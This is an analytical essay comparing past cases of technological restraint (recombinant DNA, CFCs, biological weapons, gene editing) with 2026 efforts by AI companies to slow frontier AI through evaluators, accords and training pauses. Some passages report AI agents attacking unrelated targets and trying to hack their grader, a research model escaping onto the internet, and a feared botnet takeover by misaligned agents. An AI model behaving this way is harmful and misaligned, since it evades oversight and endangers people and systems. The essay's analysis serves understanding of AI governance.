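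That meeting took place at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria. For one class of experiment, the bacteria had to be so weak that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research, so it could punish a laboratory by withdrawing its money. As scientists learned that the dangers were smaller than they had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules.

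The moratorium delayed some experiments and the guidelines limited how people could do them, but neither stopped the technology. It's unclear how well voluntary restraint would have survived more commercial pressure. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that researchers at Boyer's university broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that private companies have followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, even without NIH money.

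### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were already a large business when two chemists suggested in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat. Meanwhile, it argued that restrictions were unjustified and impractical, and warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

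The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols, while European governments mostly didn't. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. AI companies expect this kind of loss if they slow down alone. The restrictions still did some good. In a September 1986 statement, DuPont acknowledged that world CFC production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, partly because of measures that only some countries had taken. Production then began to grow again as other uses expanded.

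DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by 1980 but stopped funding the research, because customers wouldn't pay more while they could still buy CFCs. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. "The hole changed everything," the chemist Sherwood Rowland said in the Los Angeles Times article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. DuPont's own scientists concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and its managers expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing.

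In its September statement, DuPont backed worldwide limits on CFCs, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It estimated that substitutes could be available in about five years if manufacturers had the right incentives. Its scientists still thought there was no immediate danger, so new evidence about the ozone layer explains only part of the company's change in position. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the main CFCs had become barely profitable, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies had the skill to make them. A global limit would create a market for the substitutes and prevent European competitors from undercutting DuPont.

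A joint rule also suited DuPont, which Maxwell and Briscoe say preferred a watered-down international agreement to stricter American rules. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". AI companies that support national standards over stronger state laws may be making a similar choice. Falkner (2005) writes that firms "are not simply rule-takers", because their decisions about technology affect which rules governments think are possible.

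The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to freeze consumption of CFCs and then halve production by 2000. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The following March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, less than a week after a scientific panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the protocol has halted 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

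Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on CFC substitutes made political agreement possible. That is partly right, but DuPont had shelved its substitutes because governments gave it no reason to develop them. Some customers also adapted faster than DuPont expected. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning circuit boards, without waiting for DuPont's replacement.

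Cheating was hard to hide for long, because CFCs stay in the air and can be detected without searching every factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

### Biological weapons

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries. Britain had drafted a treaty against such weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, although Soviet leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion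 of their programme at the end of 1971.

The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. In the run-up to a war, some could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme any country has undertaken.

Sharpe suggests that biological weapons were relatively easy to give up because countries had more effective weapons and no direct economic reason to keep them. This helps explain the American decision. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and kept its biological ones, so a country won't necessarily give something up just because it would lose little by doing so.

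Historians disagree about how far the Soviets acted from fear. Belfield writes that they assumed the Americans would cheat. American agencies had given them false evidence of this through a double agent, who told them that the US programme was secretly continuing. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports on a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who thought this disinformation may have led the Soviets to make more anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that he didn't think it had affected the decision to violate the convention. Both conclusions could be right if the disinformation influenced which weapons the Soviets made but not whether they cheated.

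Outsiders had reasons to suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But nobody had the right to inspect the laboratory, and the West didn't get a detailed account of the programme until the head of a Soviet research facility defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter as many as 15 times in little more than a year. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

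Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if others catch it. It does better by cheating whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could reasonably think it was unlikely to be caught. Even after the defection, the penalty seems to have been too small to make it stop. An agreement on AI would therefore need a way to detect secret training runs, and the other countries would have to decide in advance how to respond to one.

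The Biological Weapons Convention didn't stop the technology, but it seems to have done some good. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states and no documented case in its first 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. It's hard to know how much credit the convention deserves, because countries had already agreed in 1925 not to use such weapons in war, and most have other reasons to avoid them.

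### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, made such changes cheap enough for a small team to attempt. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit co-hosted by China's academy of sciences said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad public agreement.

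This norm had no inspectors or shared penalties. Most countries with relevant rules prohibited the practice, but China's guidelines at the time lacked clear criminal penalties. Hundreds of laboratories and fertility clinics probably had most of the necessary skills. Few people had much to gain from breaking the norm, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing one without it.

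In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had, although doctors could already safely prevent a father from passing on the virus. He gave the Associated Press the familiar justification that if he didn't do it, someone else would.

The breach became public just before He Jiankui planned to present his work, after a journalist found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had known about his plans but hadn't publicly warned of them. Scientists around the world condemned him. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on implanting edited embryos. It would last perhaps five years, with each country promising not to allow the practice.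 A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison that December, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

He Jiankui predicted that someone else would create gene-edited babies, but no other scientist is known to have done so. A third child whose embryo he had edited was born in 2019. The norm against this has held fairly well given that thousands of people have the skills to break it, though secret cases are possible and the norm may weaken if editing becomes safer. It still leaves room for other uses of the technology. Doctors can use CRISPR to treat patients in ways that their children won't inherit, and some countries allow research on embryos that nobody will implant.

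### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Why restraint looked futile | Who could do it | Cost of giving it up | Could others see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | Germany might get it first | At first, only a few large states | Possible defeat, if Germany had built one | Not reliably during the war | The United States built it, and an arms race followed |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Others planned the experiment Berg gave up | A small but growing number of laboratories | Some months of research | Often, through colleagues, publications and funders | A short delay, then safety rules |
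| **CFCs** | Foreign producers would take the market | Fewer than half a dozen major producers | Moderate, and substitutes could be profitable | Yes, in the atmosphere | Nearly complete stop |
| **Biological weapons** | Rivals might cheat | Many states | Low for states with nuclear weapons | Rarely | A ban, with massive Soviet cheating |
| **Heritable gene editing** | Someone else would do it | Many laboratories and clinics | Low for most families | Sometimes, after the birth | One known offender, then stricter rules |
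| **Frontier AI** | Rivals in the United States and China would continue | A few companies, dependent on a few chip suppliers | Very high commercially, and perhaps militarily | Large data centres, yes; their use and better methods, less so | No binding limit on pace yet |

AI is worth far more than most of the technologies that people gave up. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product, while Google's parent company alone planned to spend more than a hundred times that on equipment and buildings in 2026. The atomic bomb is the only technology in the table with comparable military importance, and the country that was able to build it did so. Maas adds that people have found it easier to give up technologies that take a long time to develop and make no money while in development. AI companies can sell every generation of their models. Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny* objects more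 generally that there is no "we" who decides what humanity builds.

The lack of a single decision-maker doesn't by itself rule out an agreement on AI. No single body decided to phase out CFCs, but a handful of producers and several dozen governments were enough. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, and they depend on even fewer suppliers of advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, while a scientist can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. AI therefore looks more like CFCs than like biological weapons in the number of actors involved.

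DuPont had to stop selling its product, whereas AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause in training more capable ones. They would lose the expected profits from the next generation, which are a large part of what their investors are paying for, but a joint pause would keep them from losing customers to each other's new models. However, they have no obvious equivalent of the substitutes DuPont could sell instead, and a safer model may not earn more than a dangerous one.

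An early agreement might be easier than a late one, because nobody would have to give up a superintelligence they already had. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread once the designs and skills exist. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and methods improve, and may not recognise the point of no return. He recommends measures that require little now and keep restraint possible.

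Even a good inspection system would have less time to work than in the ozone case. Several years of illegal CFC production did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly. A secret AI project might gain a decisive lead in much less time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a pause between two leading powers can benefit both, but holds only while each has time to respond to the other's secret progress.

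Better training methods would shorten that time during the pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that they would also make any limit on hardware less effective. At the usual threefold improvement a year, a forbidden training run would need only 1/243 as much computation after a five-year pause as at its start. Inspectors who began by monitoring a few enormous data centres would have to monitor much smaller ones too, and more people would be able to break the agreement. CFC factories did not become easier to hide at anything like that rate. To keep AI training from becoming easier to hide, governments would have to tighten the limits on computing power every year or restrict research into more efficient training.

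## What joint action to slow AI achieved in 2026

No government yet limits how fast companies can improve their AI models, but in 2026 the people who run those companies began asking for limits. By December, two of the companies had also slowed some of their own work.

Anthropic raised the idea of a joint slowdown on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*. It thought the world should "have the option" of slowing down, and offered to research how developers could check that their rivals had stopped. It also thought a meaningful pause would have to include developers in several countries. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) overstates this as a call for the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* more accurately says that Anthropic wanted the labs to prepare for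 a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors.

In July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, though other counts are above 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and said the world lacked the tools to do so deliberately.

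Amodei asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on September 12 at 10 a.m. New York time. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

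Berkowitz writes that Musk's support was a shock because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. But Musk had signed the best known of them, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He registered xAI that same month, which is a good reason to look at what the companies did after September as well as what their leaders said.

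### Who would have to take each step

Amodei divided his plan according to who would have to act.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Each company by itself | Anthropic and OpenAI have begun |
| **Common safety standards and limits on pace** | Frontier developers in democracies, with government help for some of it | Six companies have agreed on controls and audits, but not on pace |
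| **Global coordination** | Governments, including authoritarian ones | The United States and China have agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel |

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He doesn't mean that companies should stop training models. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Without them, a company that slowed down would have to take its rivals' word that they had slowed down too.

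He also ranked the possible agreements between governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get rival governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

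This ranking roughly follows how much each government would have to give up. The United States and China would both lose very little by stopping terrorists from using AI to make a virus. Each would give up much more by keeping to a speed limit, especially if the other didn't.

In June, Anthropic wanted developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. In September, Amodei no longer made any slowdown conditional on China's participation. He wanted companies in democracies to start slowing down without China, but only as far as their lead allowed.

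But he still treated the pace of development as something companies had to settle together. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting evaluators in. Eleven weeks later he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for other companies. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. So a company could slow down by itself, at least for a few weeks.

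### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei asked what anyone would have done with the extra time from a pause in 2023, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This is a good objection to pausing for alignment experiments, but it is less convincing against pausing for other reasons. Anthropic wrote in June that countries had taken decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms control treaties, and added, "We don't have that long." Engineers can work out how to inspect a data centre without a model capable of deception, so starting in 2023 would have given them three more years.

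He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic had published some evidence of this in June, when its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's systems as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate is probably too high as well, but even a doubling would be a large change in a few years.

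Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

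The figure of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's guess, and the period doesn't begin until March 2027. The incident is stronger evidence, because it happened at a leading company with a large safety staff. It may also have made agreement easier, because companies that had disagreed for years about hypothetical dangers could all read about the same attack, and Anthropic and Meta had found less severe problems in their own tests.

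### Outsiders with badges and laptops

Embedded evaluators are the part of the September plan that companies have carried out most fully. Amodei wanted evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six METR employees this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

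Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. In mid-November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire specialise in understanding what happens inside them. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

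A delay that might not matter much for a report on how a company tests for biological weapons would matter a lot for an agreement on pace. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one of them broke the agreement in March, its rivals would need to know by April, because by August it could have overtaken them.

The evaluators also have no power to stop a training run. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but the company can ignore it. A report is still better than none, because customers, employees and legislators can respond to it, and most of them had no independent information of this kind before.

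Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. If they're right, a METR employee with a badge and a laptop might learn less than the arrangement suggests.

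### Pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

OpenAI has paused training twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The announcement came after the Hugging Face attack but more than three weeks before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's other work continued, and ten days later the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

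The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to wider internal use, and again before release.

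These pauses gave OpenAI time to make repairs, which is close to what Amodei means by pacing. But OpenAI paused in response to its own accidents, the Hugging Face attack and the escape onto the internet, rather than to keep an agreement. It had already paused once before the September statements, so it would probably have paused after the second accident even if Amodei had written nothing.

Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company's other new restraint is a 14-day wait before using a model for capabilities research. Lotz reports that the company calls this wait experimental. It could therefore drop the wait if it proves too burdensome.

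Anthropic argued in June that pausing alone would achieve little, but it has now accepted some of the lost progress that comes with doing so. At double the normal pace of AI progress, a full six-week pause would lose about twelve weeks of normal progress. But Anthropic has only delayed the start of training a new model. Its researchers can still run experiments and improve existing models, so the delay will probably set it back by less than six weeks.

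The other large developers appear to have done less. Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House accord, and Hassabis and Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay. None of the three seems to have announced embedded evaluators with employee-like access, or a delay to a frontier model for safety reasons. They may have taken precautions they haven't made public, but their rivals can't rely on those.

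### What six companies signed

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the people who signed the accord with Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

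1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The steps the accord advocated are only partly similar to embedded evaluators, though Amodei described them as similar in November. An auditor could satisfy the accord's third layer by visiting twice a year, without an office or continuing access. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so the public and rival companies wouldn't necessarily learn what they found. The accord therefore does little to help companies trust each other.

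None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. Nvidia could slow all the other signatories by selling them fewer chips, but the accord applies to developers' controls on their models, not to the supply of chips.

The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". If Sacks's view is common in the administration, signing may have made a stronger federal rule less likely for a while, because officials could say that the companies had already dealt with the problem.

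The accord probably means the most change for companies that previously had no outside evaluator or independent board committee. Anthropic had already promised more than the third layer requires. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could later use these meetings to discuss the pace of AI development, though antitrust law still restricts what they can agree on.

On the day Brockman signed, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and presented a new personal assistant, among other products. Basu treats this as a sign that the company was racing ahead, but training of its most capable models was paused that day. The pause was short, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout.

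### Whether AI development slowed

OpenAI published the best public measure of the pace of AI progress, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

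This is strong evidence that OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026, but it is very little help in judging the effect of the September statements. METR's faster period begins months before them, and a model that OpenAI finished in October was probably in preparation well before Amodei's essay.

OpenAI's pauses were also too short to show up clearly in a measure that depends on a few models. If they had stopped all progress in pretraining for 25 days out of about 320, they would have reduced a speed-up from about 7.6-fold to sevenfold. The real effect was probably smaller, since the August pause covered only some reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

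New models have also continued to appear quickly since September:

- Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12.
- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9.
- Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted this as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

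Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The company that had called for a slowdown had the highest-scoring model on that index two months after its call.

Companies had probably done most of the work on these models before September 12, so these releases don't show that the statements failed. If Anthropic starts its next pretraining run in January instead of November, its releases won't reflect the delay until 2027.

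A real slowdown would be hard to see this early. If the statements had made every company 10% slower from the day Amodei published, the frontier would have been about eight days behind its earlier pace by December 5, 12 weeks later. Release dates move by more than that for ordinary reasons, such as a bug or a rival's launch.

There is also no way to compare the AI industry with one in which nobody signed anything. The essay came out amid an election campaign, a researcher's widely read resignation and public alarm about hacking incidents. Any of these could explain a slowdown, and if the companies sped up instead, they might have sped up even more without the statements.

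Data on how companies use their chips would be more direct evidence. If a developer moved a tenth of its computing power from making models more capable to safety research, outsiders might not notice for months, but an embedded evaluator could see it within days. Companies that want credit for slowing down could let METR publish the share of computing power they devote to each every quarter. Company-wide figures would reveal much less to competitors than details of particular experiments would.

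### Restricting findings about cryptography

The most recent joint action concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found weaknesses in it, and the companies had told the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

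The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagrees with slowing this research. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. This is a replaceability claim like the ones AI companies make, since it assumes that someone else will find the same weaknesses if Anthropic and OpenAI stop looking. But Goldwasser uses it to argue for research that helps defenders.

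The gaps between developers give a rough idea of how long the findings might stay secret. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and the discoveries depended mainly on having a strong model, researchers in China could find the same weaknesses within about a year. A spy or a talented mathematician could uncover them sooner. Replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government systems usually takes years, so the findings would stop being secret long before that work was finished.

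Goldwasser's objection is therefore strong against a long pause, but weaker against keeping the details of an attack secret for a few months. Defenders need to know which systems to replace first, but not necessarily how to break them. US officials were already urging a faster switch to new methods that week, so people could prepare while the companies withheld the details.

This agreement was probably much easier to reach than one on the pace of AI development would be. Neither company earns much from publishing attacks on cryptography, and both would suffer if criminals used them. But the agreement covers only two developers, and Google or a Chinese company could make the same discoveries and decide differently.

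### Publicity, an election and share offerings

Critics have suggested self-interested motives for the calls to slow down. Fudan University notes that, days before publishing its June paper, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A warning that a company's AI might soon build its own successors also advertises that AI's abilities. Sacks suggested that the September statements might be "an election-season psyop", since the midterms were less than two months away. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen.

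Karpf, who criticised Anthropic for not delaying its share offering, thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) also saw forces still pushing for acceleration, despite rare agreement among the major labs on something so important.

OpenAI delayed its public offering. Altman said it had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. This is some evidence of sincerity, but the delay may not have hurt OpenAI much. Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

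The timing of Anthropic's later actions is a better test of its motives. If the company had called for a slowdown only to help its share offering or influence the election, it would have had little reason to continue once both were over. The election was on November 3 and Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, but Amodei announced the training delay, the 14-day wait and his proposals for legislation on November 30. Anthropic stood to lose more from these than from anything he had committed it to in September.

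This counts against the explanations based on the election and the offering. It doesn't rule out the wish to avoid a crackdown, which became more urgent after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Amodei was asking for fairly strict rules by then, but a company can prefer strict rules it helped design to stricter ones it didn't. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious.

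### What companies learn from each other's promises

A company's promise can change what its rivals do, even if the company makes it partly for publicity. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

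Suppose companies A and B would each slow down if they expected the other to. Even if A has privately heard that B is willing, A might not slow down, because it isn't sure that B has heard the same about A. A public statement signed by the leaders of both companies would remove that doubt.

But the statement has to be believable, and a company can easily endorse a slowdown without being willing to slow down. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is willing. A willing company would certainly endorse the idea in public, and an unwilling one would do so 80% of the time for the good publicity. If B endorses it, A should raise its estimate only to 56%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. In the payoff table where holding back can be the best choice, A's estimate has to be at least 67% for A to hold back.

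Giving something up is much stronger evidence of willingness to slow down than making a statement. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is willing, and that half of willing companies would delay a model by six weeks but only a tenth of unwilling ones would. A's estimate then rises to 83% if B delays its model and falls to 36% if it doesn't. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why Anthropic's delay should affect its rivals' expectations more than the statements of September 12 did.

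So far, companies have visibly matched each other only on the easier steps. OpenAI promised evaluators within hours of Anthropic doing so, and had agreements with them about two months later. As of December 5, no other developer appears to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's, though they had had less than a week to do so.

The calculation also suggests a problem for companies that support a slowdown but haven't slowed down. After Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan, Google released four models in seven weeks. Google's leaders may still be willing to take part in a joint slowdown. Most of the work on those models was probably done before September, but Google's rivals can't see that, or what it has planned for the spring. If they judge Google by its releases, they may decide there's no point in waiting for it.
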